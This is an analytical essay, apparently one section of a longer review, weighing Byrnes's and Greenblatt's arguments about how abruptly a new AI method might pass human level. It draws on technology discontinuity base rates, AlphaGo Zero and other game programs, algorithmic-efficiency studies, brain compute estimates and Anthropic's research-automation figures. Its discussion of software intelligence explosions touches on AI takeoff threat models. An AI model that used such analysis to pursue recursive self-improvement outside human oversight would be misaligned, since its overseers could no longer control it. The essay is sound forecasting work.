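Of the ten events, only nuclear weapons clearly fit the pattern of a method that does nothing until it is complete. A chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so nobody could have sold a bomb containing a tenth of that amount. Even so, the jump was in explosive power per unit of weight, and Grace found no clear sign that the first nuclear weapons made explosions cheaper. The project that built them cost about \$23 billion in 2018 money. A government had spent heavily on the right method for years, as Christiano would expect, but in secret.

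The Atlantic flights show how a record can jump while the technology behind it improves steadily. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed the fastest liners reached in 1909. If it had had enough range to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Aeroplanes didn't get that range until 1919, when they were about four times as fast as the liners, so the speed record for crossings reflected sixteen years of gradual progress all at once. Missiles caused another jump in 1957, which Grace thinks anyone watching rocket speeds could have predicted.

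Byrnes's forecast has the same structure, but the threshold is being able to do what language models can't, rather than having the range to cross the ocean. However, aeroplanes were already useful before 1919, in war and over shorter distances. For his forecast to hold, incomplete versions of his method would have to have no such uses, or only ones that people overlook.

Jumps were most common in measures that weren't the main point of the product. Features such as the size of a ship averaged 4.6 jumps per trend equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, compared with 0.7 for everything else. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother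 where people are trying hardest, although Grace lists that idea as still to be checked.

#### How far the base rates carry

The researchers chose trends that they thought were likely to contain jumps, so they treat the frequencies they found as a rough upper limit. Large, robust discontinuities occurred about once per thousand years of a trend, which would give a particular trend a 1% chance of one in a decade. But they accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the trends. The 1% figure is the starting point for a forecast of the next ten years, though the 14% figure might be a better one for predicting how a very large amount of progress will arrive. An independent forecaster who sorted 50 technologies by looser standards put 12, or 24%, in his category for big discontinuities.

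Only two of the trends were about AI. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that made deep learning famous, was a few years ahead of the trend in an image-labelling contest, but that trend covered only the two previous years. Neither counted as a discontinuity, because the study ignored jumps of less than ten years ahead of trend.

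That cut-off makes the study a poor guide to a stage that might last three years. Greenblatt's figures imply that effective compute grows 20-fold a year, so ten years of progress would be a factor of ten trillion. A new method that crossed Davidson's four-step gap in a day would be only about three years ahead of the trend, so AI Impacts would not record it as a discontinuity in effective compute.

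## How fast a learner that does not imitate would pass human level

Byrnes expects a brain-like method to pass through the human range quickly, partly because it would not learn by copying people. Game-playing programs are the best available test of this, because developers have trained some on human games and others from scratch, and ratings show how both compare with human players.

### What imitation adds, and where it stops

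Imitation could produce an automation stage because it gives a network useful skills early but limits it to roughly what people already know. The early skill is uneven, since people have written far more about some subjects than others. The limit arises partly because training treats an imitator's answer as an error when it is better than the human expert's.

A program that learns from scratch has to discover even the basics by trial and error, but it is still rewarded for winning after it reaches human level. Nothing in the training makes it slow down there, because the best human is just another opponent.

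*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compared the two kinds of learning directly. Its program, AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing predecessor of AlphaZero, was given only the rules and started with random play. For any position, its neural network estimates a probability for each move and who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to guide 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, and this search usually finds better moves than the network suggests on its own. Gradient descent then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the eventual winner. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

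The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict moves from human games. It was stronger at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours. The imitator still predicted more of the moves professionals played, 54% compared with 49%, but was much worse at winning. Both networks learned by gradient descent, so gradient descent alone can't explain why the imitator stopped improving at a lower level.

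Human examples need not limit a program that also learns in other ways. AlphaGo Master, a closely related program, started with human games, improved through self-play, and beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. Language models that go through reinforcement learning after imitation resemble Master more than they resemble the pure imitator, although success is much easier to judge in Go than in most intellectual work.

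### AlphaGo Zero's climb

Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games. Greenblatt read two ratings off the learning curve of AlphaGo Zero's three-day first run. He puts the program at about 2400 at hour 15, roughly the level of the 1,000th best human, and at about 4000 at hour 40, somewhat better than the best human. A 1,600-point lead makes a player a 10,000-to-1 favorite in a single game.

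Other results from the experiment support Greenblatt's upper figure. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, after 36 hours. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739 and won its match 4–1. Winning four games in five corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, which would put Lee Sedol near 3,500, though five games are too few to be sure. AlphaGo Zero may therefore have passed the best humans a little earlier than Greenblatt suggests. Greenblatt's lower figure rests on the plotted curve, and a sample game from hour 19 is compatible with it. By then the program had learned the fundamentals of the game, whereas at hour 3 it had greedily captured stones like a beginner.

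Silver and colleagues report that learning progressed smoothly throughout, but the system still crossed the upper human range in about a day. That speed surprised people who followed the field. *Alpha Go Zero comments* records its writer's earlier guess that learning Go from scratch would take between three months and several years, if learning from human games took about a month.

A curve from one run can make an improvement seem to need less extra computation than it does. Developers usually train with large steps first and smaller ones later, and a network often improves when the steps shrink. AlphaGo Zero's steps stayed at their original size for the first 400,000 of 700,000 updates, or until about hour 41 if the updates came at a steady pace. A run planned to finish at hour 15 would have shrunk the steps earlier and probably ended up rated above 2400. Greenblatt also notes that a second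 run, with a larger network and 40 days of training, seems to have needed more computation to reach the same ratings. He guesses that the original AlphaGo, which started from human games, moved through the human range substantially more slowly, but his evidence is only circumstantial.

### One run and a whole field

The field of computer Go took far longer than a day to cross the range of human skill. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that programs were better than human beginners by 1987 and did not reach the top human level until 2017, at least 30 years later. For chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives about 49 years, from a beginner-level program in 1957 to one whose rating exceeded the highest human rating in 2006. Korzekwa (2020) estimates about 21 years for the video game StarCraft.

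The starting dates are uncertain. The 1957 chess rating comes from a published chart that cites no source, and early Go programs did not usually play in human tournaments. Better records might move these dates by years, but the intervals measured from them would still be decades long.

A more serious objection, raised by one participant in the takeoff debates, is that Go programs took decades to cross the human range only if that range starts with people who hardly play. He guessed that if everyone trained hard, an unusually bad player would be about ten stones (Go's handicap unit) weaker than the best. He thought that doubling the size of the network added about one stone of strength at AlphaZero's level, so crossing even this narrower range would take a network about a thousand times as large ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$).

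Scott Alexander once argued that AI would go very quickly from the level of the worst humans to that of the best. In *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, he called the evidence against this from chess and Go very convincing, though he noted that AlphaGo was a big leap at the end of a gradual climb.

AlphaZero shows why it is misleading to confuse a program's training time with the time people have to get used to weaker programs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it went from random play to superhuman play within 24 hours, which shows how fast the method could learn once it worked. In chess, other programs had passed the best humans 11 years earlier, and before that people had 49 years to get used to programs that were worse than a champion.

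The AlphaGo programs improved at a third pace, between that of a single run and that of the field.

| Program | When it played or appeared | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | Yes, at the start | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | October 2017 | No | 5,185 |

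From Fan to Master, the AlphaGo series gained about 115 points a month. On Greenblatt's reading, AlphaGo Zero gained that much in under two hours of training. An automation stage depends mainly on the series of finished versions, because those are what people use, and nobody had a use for AlphaGo Zero's network at hour 15. But if the first finished version is already far above human level, people have no weaker versions to use. AlphaGo Zero's first finished version could be that strong because its developers had already built three strong Go programs.

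Byrnes compares language models to the Go engines that came before AlphaGo, and his future method to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt replies that, by this analogy, language models would first automate a substantial part of human work. A new method would then beat the best people over a year or two, and it would take vast computing resources, not just a small team with a few chips. AlphaGo and its successors took 15 months to go from beating the European champion to beating top professionals 60–0. That fits both Byrnes's estimate of zero to two years and Greenblatt's of six months to a few years, so it doesn't show which is right.

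The participant who questioned the width of the range also thought AlphaGo's leap came mostly from a rapid increase in research effort. He expected heavy investment in general AI to prevent a similar leap there, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a method few people are working on.

### Stratego and Generals.io

The board game Stratego is a partial counterexample to Byrnes's claim in *Foom & Doom 1* that going past human level takes very little extra research. Players can't see what their opponent's pieces are, so good play involves bluffing. DeepNash, the program in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reached the top three on an online platform for human players. Before DeepNash, Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, had never heard of a program that came close to beating an experienced human.

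About three years later, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) described Ataraxos, a program that played Pim Niemeijer, whom one Stratego veteran considers the best player ever. It won 15 games, lost one and drew four, even though he could adapt to its play and it could not adapt to his. Both programs learned through self-play, but with different algorithms. The three-year gap may reflect how much effort went into Stratego more than how hard it was to get from expert level to clear superiority. Still, reaching expert level without human examples did not lead to clear superiority within weeks.

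The passage beyond human level looks more abrupt in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only the area around their own territory. An earlier program learned first from expert replays and reached the top 25 on the public ranking. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a later program that started from random play and trained for seven days on four graphics chips. This program came first in ten weekly rankings in a row and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18.

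A player that moves at random almost never captures the enemy base, so it learns almost nothing about what works. Straka and colleagues therefore started with the two bases two to six steps apart and moved them further apart in stages. Before that change, a developer would have seen nothing worth using, which is the lack of early help that Byrnes has in mind. After a week, the program was winning 74% and 64% of its games against the best humans, a much smaller margin than AlphaGo Zero's. Hidden information probably gives weaker players more chances. Comparing the program with the earlier one doesn't isolate the effect of imitation, because the researchers had also built a new simulator that ran about 78 times as fast on the same hardware.

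### Converting computation into human skill

Greenblatt tries to express this as a rate, in standard deviations of human skill for each tenfold increase in computation. If skill follows a normal distribution, someone one standard deviation above the median is better than 84% of people in the field, and someone two above is better than about 98%.

For Go, he assumes a field of between 100,000 and a million players. With 100,000 players, the 1,000th best is 2.33 standard deviations above the median and the best is 4.26 above, a difference of about 1.9. AlphaGo Zero covered this distance between hours 15 and 40, so the rate is

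$$\frac{1.9}{\log_{10}(40/15)} \approx 4.5$$

Greenblatt reduces this to between 2 and 4, because he thinks comparisons within a run look too fast. He takes a skilled human to be 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program to be 7.5 above, which is 3 more than the best human. At a rate of $s$, covering the 5.5 standard deviations between them multiplies the computation by

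$$10^{5.5/s}$$

He summarizes the factor as 30 to 300, though the exact range for rates of 2 to 4 is a little wider. He expects a slower rate of 1.2 for general AI at about the level of top humans, which makes the factor nearly 40,000.

| Standard deviations per tenfold increase | Skilled human to strongly superhuman (5.5) | Skilled human to best human (2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Go, upper rate) | 24 times the computation | 4 times |
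| 2 (Go, lower rate) | 560 times | 18 times |
| 1.2 (general AI) | 38,000 times | 120 times |

The last column is more relevant to the automation stage, because the stage ends when AI matches the best people at everything. Greenblatt estimates that effective compute has been growing about 15-fold a year. At that pace, it would grow by the factors in the last column in about 6, 13 and 21 months. The stage would start before this period, since AI can do a fifth of the work before it is as good as a skilled human at all of it. But like the gap calculated from Davidson's framework, these factors produce a delay only if developers are already using most of the computing power they can get.

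Very little evidence supports these rates. Greenblatt calls his Redwood Research post, *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, speculative and says that 1.2 means a bit above 1, "with huge error bars". Part of his evidence is that GPT-4 outscored its predecessor, GPT-3.5, by amounts ranging from 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, an American school exam, to 1.9 on a calculus exam. He guesses that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. He also finds that each of three successive OpenAI reasoning models gained about one standard deviation in programming and mathematics contests. OpenAI said that the last used ten times as much computation as the one before, but Greenblatt had to guess the first increase.

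Human brain sizes suggest a rate of 2 to 6. This estimate extrapolates as far as Davidson's does from similar data. At a rate of 6, going from skilled to strongly superhuman would take only about eight times the computation. Greenblatt gives this comparison little weight, but it raises his estimate somewhat.

Go is hard to compare with general work for two other reasons. First, AlphaGo Zero searches through possible continuations before each move, and Greenblatt thinks the Go rate might be closer to 1 without this search. AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. Second, the general rate is based on only part of the extra computation going into skill. Redwood Research assumes that each tenfold increase also allows three times as many copies to run, each 1.25 times as fast.

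Each side can therefore reject the other's rate. The figure of 1.2 comes mostly from language models, which learned mainly by imitation, so Byrnes can say that it measures the slowdown he attributes to imitation. The figure of 4 comes from a game with fixed rules, which a program can practise millions of times and always find out who won. A brain-like AI learning to run a company would have no simulator to practise in. Human brains show that learning without one is possible, but not how much more computation it takes to go from a competent manager to a superhuman one.

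### Whether developers would add human data

Even if a system that learns from scratch would pass human level quickly, developers might not build one. Greenblatt thinks basically every method allows some mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning. He argues that developers with an early brain-like system would add human data to make it useful sooner, even if the brain does nothing similar. The system would then reach the human range while its general ability was still low, and would take longer to pass through that range. He thinks people also learn partly by imitation but gain less from it than language models do, mostly because they see much less data.

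Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which a module in Alice's brain makes her repeat, by reflex, whatever she has heard Bob say in the same situation. He expects this to hinder her learning and understanding. Being able to predict what Bob would say would help her, because she could consult an imaginary Bob and still decide for herself. Byrnes has no doubt that a brain-like learner would benefit from such predictions, but he expects one that also copies to be no better than a language model and probably worse.

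Greenblatt thinks that if data from humans makes ability rise more gradually through the human range, takeoff is slower whether the learner copies people or predicts them. Another participant added that learning from other people might also slow down near human level, for some of the same reasons that imitation does. A student can get much of the way to expertise from teachers and textbooks, but has to do without them at the frontier of the field.

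Byrnes's distinction explains why his learner could surpass people better than it explains why the learner would be useless until shortly before then. A system that could predict experts accurately would already know much of what they know, and developers could ask it for its predictions. His abrupt takeoff therefore requires that predicting experts take almost as much understanding as superintelligence does. That is possible, since a person who knows no mathematics learns little from an advanced textbook, but language models predict experts well enough to be useful without that much understanding.

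In both Go and Generals.io, developers used human data before they succeeded without it, as Greenblatt would expect. Master, which started from human games, was beating top professionals nine months before AlphaGo Zero appeared. AlphaGo Zero then beat Master 89–11, which fits Byrnes's suspicion that copying humans hinders a learner. But the match doesn't isolate the effect of human games, because Master also used hand-designed features.

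### Sudden gains in language models

Language models already learn partly by imitation and partly by reinforcement, and reinforcement learning sometimes improves them abruptly. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports experiments in which a model made almost no visible progress for a long time, then suddenly began solving many of its training problems and soon levelled off. This happened with models of 4 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and with both programming puzzles and code that simulates bouncing balls. In one case, performance eventually collapsed with further training. The researchers conclude that a model can discover new procedures through reinforcement learning, not only become more reliable at those it already has.

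The measure they used makes a jump more likely because it counts a problem as solved only if the program passes every test. A model can therefore improve at many parts of the task before its score rises. As in Byrnes's example of a 20-step solution, a higher success rate at each step can turn near-certain failure into frequent success. An employer who needs complete solutions would see the same sudden change, even if the model's skill had improved steadily.

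These experiments support Byrnes to the extent that they show a trained system going from useless to useful at a task within one run. They provide much weaker evidence about passing human level. Both models had learned from human text before the reinforcement learning began, and human programmers can already write code of this kind. Each jump also covered a narrow family of problems. An automation stage made up of such jumps could still last for years if different kinds of work became possible to automate at different times.

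## How much improvement is left to find once a new method works

Greenblatt's gradual transition depends on an early brain-like AI needing perhaps a thousand times as much computation as a brain, and on researchers taking years to close that gap. If the first working version is already close to the most efficient one, or researchers reach that efficiency within weeks, there is no automation stage.

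Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, traces this disagreement to two schools of thought in machine learning. One school thinks that once people try to do something, they very soon come close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The other thinks there are always a great many improvements left to find, which together save orders of magnitude of computation but take many thousands of person-years to discover. Byrnes belongs to the first school and associates it with Christiano, who wrote in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the data, hardware and ordinary software of 2017, could plausibly have got close to the state of the art in three years. Byrnes makes an exception for new paradigms, which he thinks can remain undiscovered for a long time.

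Nobody can measure how much a method will improve before it exists, so both schools rely on evidence from existing methods. Improvement is best documented for language models.

### Taking a Transformer apart

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had cut the computation needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which inventions were responsible.

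The researchers started with a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time, usually with an older alternative, and measured how much more computation the network needed to reach the same error. The best change to normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.87. A better optimiser, the rule that turns errors into adjustments, reduced it by a factor of 1.67. A newer way of representing word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies, by 1.17. Different schedules for shrinking the training steps made less than a 5% difference.

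Multiplying even these modest figures overstates the total. When the researchers restored four old components at once, the network needed only 1.33 times as much computation, whereas the separate tests predicted 3.55 times. They compare the separate tests to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the Model T.

They then trained networks of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to compare the Transformer with the LSTM, the design that language models commonly used before it. Some of a model's error is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly. Each tenfold increase in computation removed about 19% of the Transformer's avoidable error and 14% of the LSTM's, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 8 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach one level of error and 29 times as much to reach a lower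 one. A Transformer with the old components improved with scale almost as fast as a modern one, so nearly all of this growing advantage came from switching from the LSTM to the Transformer.

The other change whose benefit grew with scale corrected how developers used extra computation. Until 2022, the standard advice was to spend most of it on a larger network. Developers then learned that they should increase the amount of training text just as fast as the size of the network. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit from published formulas instead of testing it, and assumed that developers had followed the old advice.

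Extrapolated to the large training runs of 2023, the switch to the Transformer improves efficiency by a factor of 352, the correction by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,400. That is nearly 12 doublings, more than 10 of which come from the first two changes.

The extrapolation goes from experiments that took three days on eight chips to runs at least ten thousand times as large. If the difference between the two designs' rates of improvement were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to almost 36,000. The conclusion that these two changes account for most of the gain is more reliable than the total, because it held in every variation the researchers tried.

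### Progress without new algorithms

A single invention whose advantage grows with scale can look like a steady stream of inventions. Suppose a new design needs half as much computation as the old one in a small training run, and its advantage doubles each time the run becomes ten times as large, which is roughly what Gundlach and colleagues' measurements imply for the Transformer. If a laboratory adopts the design and makes its largest run ten times as large every year for five years, the old design would then need $2 \times 2^5 = 64$ times as much computation to match it.

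Someone who compares each year's model with the old design will report that algorithms have become 32 times better in five years, although nobody has changed the algorithm since the first day. If the baseline is the new design, they will report no progress. A researcher who still has only the original small computer will have gained a factor of two.

Byrnes thinks this is mostly what happened between 2018 and 2025. Apart from the Transformer and the 2022 correction, he estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm have saved less than a factor of ten in compute since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes a factor of up to 3 to mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only some parts of the network for each word, less than 1.5 to the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and 2 to tricks they left out. Multiplied together, these come to at most 9.

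He attributes the rest of the progress partly to better training data, which companies pay for. Engineers also adapt the software to each new generation of chips. This takes a lot of work, and the gains are limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. Some inventions let models read much longer texts, and he doesn't know how to measure their effect. Others, such as reinforcement learning, gave models new abilities, which he doesn't count as efficiency. He says he wrote the post quickly and has no experience of training language models.

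His check on these figures is nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Andrej Karpathy, who published nanochat, puts its training cost at \$73, compared with about \$43,000 for GPT-2. The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, which Byrnes splits as

$$600 = 6 \times 5 \times 2.5 \times 8$$

for cheaper hardware, a better learning algorithm, engineering, and better data. Without the cheaper hardware, that leaves a factor of 100, or nearly a doubling every year, of which the learning algorithm contributes 26% a year. But Byrnes chose the four factors to fit the total. The example shows that his account is possible, and someone who swapped the 5 and the 8 would get the same total.

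A later experiment is better evidence. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. The newest recipe saved a factor of 3.7 over the oldest, and the newest text saved a factor of 12. Using both saved a factor of only about 15, since these gains don't multiply either. Their figure for recipes is well below Byrnes's limit of ten. They add that this figure understates the value of the recipes, because many of the changes mattered mainly for keeping very large training runs from breaking down, and that careful selection of text may matter less for large models.

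### Why other estimates are higher

Ho, writing for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, now guesses that the computation needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, faster than the rate of about threefold he estimated in 2024. He gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

He warns that the studies behind such figures have very little data. One common method compares two models of similar ability to see how much less computation the later one used. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training computation. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain every month, or about 240 million-fold a year.

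Ho also finds it hard to believe that algorithms improved as fast as his own figure suggests. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs aren't that different. He thinks better data and gains that grow with scale both explain much of the figure, but he isn't sure that together they account for all of it. Scale can't be the full explanation, since models kept improving over a year in which training runs hardly grew.

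Much of the gap between 30% a year and tenfold a year therefore comes from what people count. Ho includes data and reinforcement learning, and Byrnes leaves both out. One commenter on Byrnes's post objected that reinforcement learning belongs with the algorithms, because it lets a small model match a larger one trained without it. Another listed 15 published techniques that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including an optimiser that he thought saved a factor of two by itself. One of the researchers replied that their study stopped in 2023. The second commenter also pointed out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, did as well on one test as public models from 2023 that used ten times the computation. He saw this as a sign of unpublished know-how, while Byrnes noted that DeepMind had trained Gopher on about 20 times as much text from books.

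The table shows how long a thousandfold gap would last if a new method improved at each of these rates.

| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Time to close a thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipes (Patel and Han) | 1.24 times | 32 years |
| Core algorithm since 2018 (Byrnes) | At most 1.3 times | At least 26 years |
| Recipes and data together (Patel and Han) | 1.57 times | 15 years |
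| Nanochat, without cheaper hardware (Byrnes) | 1.9 times | 10 to 11 years |
| All changes, 2012–2023 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1 times | 9 years |
| All software, including data (Epoch AI) | 10 times (2 to 50) | 3 years (10 to 1.8) |

If a new method starts a thousandfold below its ceiling, every row would give a delay long enough for Greenblatt's argument. Byrnes takes the same slow rates as evidence that no such gap exists. He thinks the core algorithm improved slowly because there was little left to improve, so a new method would also start near its ceiling.

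Slow progress is consistent with either reading. We can't tell which is right without knowing how efficient a language model could be, and nobody knows that. Byrnes himself expects a brain-like learner to need about a thousand times less computation than the language models of 2022. If he is right, a large and well-funded field has missed a far better learning algorithm. He could answer that this algorithm belongs to a different method, but then his first school of thought covers only improvements close to what people are already doing.

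### Fixed chips and faster research

Gains that grow with scale also affect how fast AI could improve once it does the research itself. A software intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement through better software on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that this dependence on scale can make such an explosion look either more or less likely.

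Rapid improvement without larger computers looks less likely if we expect the future to resemble the past. Forethought uses the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to compare efficiency gains between 2017 and 2025. The gain was 21,400-fold when training runs were growing, but would have been 155-fold for someone who had stayed at a fixed, small amount of computation. At that fixed amount, efficiency doubles every 13 months instead of every 7, and almost all of the progress still comes from the Transformer. AI researchers who couldn't build larger computers would be working under these slower conditions.

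An intelligence explosion looks more likely if larger computers make new improvements possible. Some ideas help only in large runs, so nobody knows how many will work at scales that developers have only just reached. Automated researchers with a huge stock of chips from the start might find many of them at once, and slow progress on small computers would be a poor guide to what they could do.

How much a new method improves on existing ones also depends on when it is found. An idea that would save a factor of 3 in compute today might save a factor of 100 if someone finds it years later, when training runs are much bigger. A method that stays obscure for a decade could therefore bring a larger jump than if people had adopted it early. Gundlach and colleagues add that some algorithms might do worse than existing ones in small tests but better in large ones, so researchers could discard a good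 idea. This helps to explain how an important method could look useless for years. It doesn't support the scenario in which a small team succeeds on ten chips, because such a method would show its advantage only on very large computers.

### How much computation a brain-like learner needs

The efficiency gap also determines whether a crude version of a method can run at all. A version that needs a thousand times as much computation as a brain is useful only if somebody has that much computing power.

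Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy concluded that $10^{15}$ operations a second are more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. Over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to $10^{24}$ operations. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about brains and AI hardware, reaches a similar figure by a different method in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023). He estimates that the connections between neurons perform about $10^{14}$ simple operations a second. Today's chips do this kind of work less efficiently, so he estimates that training an equivalent artificial network would take $10^{24}$ to $10^{26}$ operations.

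Byrnes's guess of one gaming chip is much lower. He expects about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, or some $3.5 \times 10^{13}$ a second over an 18-year childhood, which is about a thirtieth of Carlsmith's figure. The table shows how long 100,000 chips, each doing $10^{15}$ operations a second without interruption, would take to train an efficient version and one that needs a thousand times as much computation.

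| Operations for the efficient version | Training time, efficient version | Training time, a thousand times less efficient |
|---|---|---|
| $2 \times 10^{22}$ (Byrnes) | 3 minutes | 2.3 days |
| $10^{24}$ (Carlsmith; Cannell's low figure) | 2.8 hours | 4 months |
| $10^{26}$ (Cannell's high figure) | 12 days | 32 years |

In the last row, nobody could train the crude version until developers had made it perhaps a hundred times more efficient, so that part of the improvement would happen before the method was useful. With Byrnes's figure, a large laboratory could train the crude version over a weekend. His low estimate supports his claim that a small team could do it, but it also means that Greenblatt's clumsy early systems would take very little computation to try. To rule out an automation stage, Byrnes has to rely on his other claim, that an incomplete version would do nothing useful however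 much computation it had.

Memory is a separate obstacle to using one chip. According to Cannell (2022), *Brain Efficiency*, a single graphics chip from 2021 has enough computing power to run a brain-sized network at the brain's slow speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. A developer would need about a thousand chips, which could run about a thousand copies at once. Byrnes's guess holds only if the useful contents of a brain fit in far less memory than its connections suggest.

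#### Whether the brain leaves room for improvement

Cannell's main argument is that the brain is already close to the physical limit of energy efficiency. Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as the theoretical minimum for its computations. If so, hardware could keep improving for decades after AI matched the brain's efficiency, and an AI might make those decades of improvements quickly. Cannell calculates that, for its size, the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit, because moving signals along its wiring and multiplying them reliably both take energy. Matching the brain's efficiency would then use up most of the possible improvement, leaving little for a sudden takeoff.

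*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, 2023) replied that these are limits of known engineering, not of physics. Cannell's estimate of about 6,000 electronvolts for one multiplication assumes that the hardware represents numbers by signal strength, as the brain does. A digital circuit could in principle do the multiplication with less than a third of an electronvolt, and moving information requires no minimum amount of energy. Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, the only kind people know how to build, and conceded that he should say so every time.

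Even if he is right about conventional computers, his limit applies to thinking per watt, and developers can buy more power. By his comparison, a chip drawing 300 watts does about as much computation as a brain drawing 10. A 10-megawatt data centre could power chips with the raw computing capacity of over 30,000 brains.

Energy efficiency also has little to do with the gap Greenblatt describes, which is in software and lies below the brain's level. A crude learning algorithm can waste almost all the computation an efficient chip provides. On software, Cannell argues that evolution searched the possible designs for hundreds of millions of years and AI researchers have rediscovered the same solutions, so a sudden large improvement is unlikely. When a commenter asked how Einstein could have been so much more productive than an average scientist without using more computation, Cannell replied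 that fame exaggerates such differences. Participants in the debate about thermodynamics thought his case on software was much weaker than his case on hardware, and he agreed that it was "softer and less quantitative".

One of Cannell's examples fits Byrnes's view surprisingly well. Every few years, new video-game hardware made better graphics possible, and programmers soon got nearly everything out of it that they could. Cannell thinks AI researchers also approach the limits of a method quickly, but he expects those limits to be near what large neural networks already do. Byrnes puts them far higher. Reaching them quickly would therefore produce an abrupt takeoff if Byrnes is right about the limits, but hardly any takeoff if Cannell is.

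### What carries over to a different method

Byrnes thinks two differences make his case stronger than the history of language models would suggest. His method would not get its abilities from a body of training data, so there would be no equivalent of the large gains that language models got from better data. It would also need little computation, so researchers could test an idea in hours. He suspects that the mistake about how much text to train on lasted until 2022 partly because finding it required a series of enormous training runs.

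Both differences depend on whether his picture of the method is right. A learner that had to gather its own experience might also improve a lot if its developers gave it better things to experience, as a student does with a better teacher. Quick tests of small systems would miss any gain that appears only in larger ones.

A larger problem is that the estimate depends on where one starts counting. Byrnes's factor of ten leaves out the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues put at a factor of about 77 for the training runs of 2017. LSTMs already worked before that switch; they learned from text and predicted it tolerably well. If the first brain-like system to impress anyone is comparable to an LSTM, most of the improvement will still be to come, and it may come from a single idea. The length of the automation stage would then depend on how long people took to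 have that idea, which neither a yearly rate of improvement nor the number of researchers would predict well.

In image recognition, the computation needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, according to a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown that Gundlach and colleagues cite. Because the target stayed at AlexNet's level, growing training runs can't have inflated this figure as they do for language models. A 44-fold gain after a method's first major success is more than Byrnes's school would lead one to expect, but much less than the thousandfold gap in Greenblatt's example. Byrnes says that an analysis of image recognition might count against his view, and that he hasn't checked.

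## What the automation record of language models shows about their successors

Language models are the only method whose progress through an automation stage anyone has measured. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and reports how much of its own research they do. By mid-2026, Claude was writing 80% of the company's code and human review had become the slowest step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic called this an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can get.

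Anthropic later tried to measure research as a whole. Its R&D Automation Index grades work on a scale that Epoch AI developed, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of the work had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents worked at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

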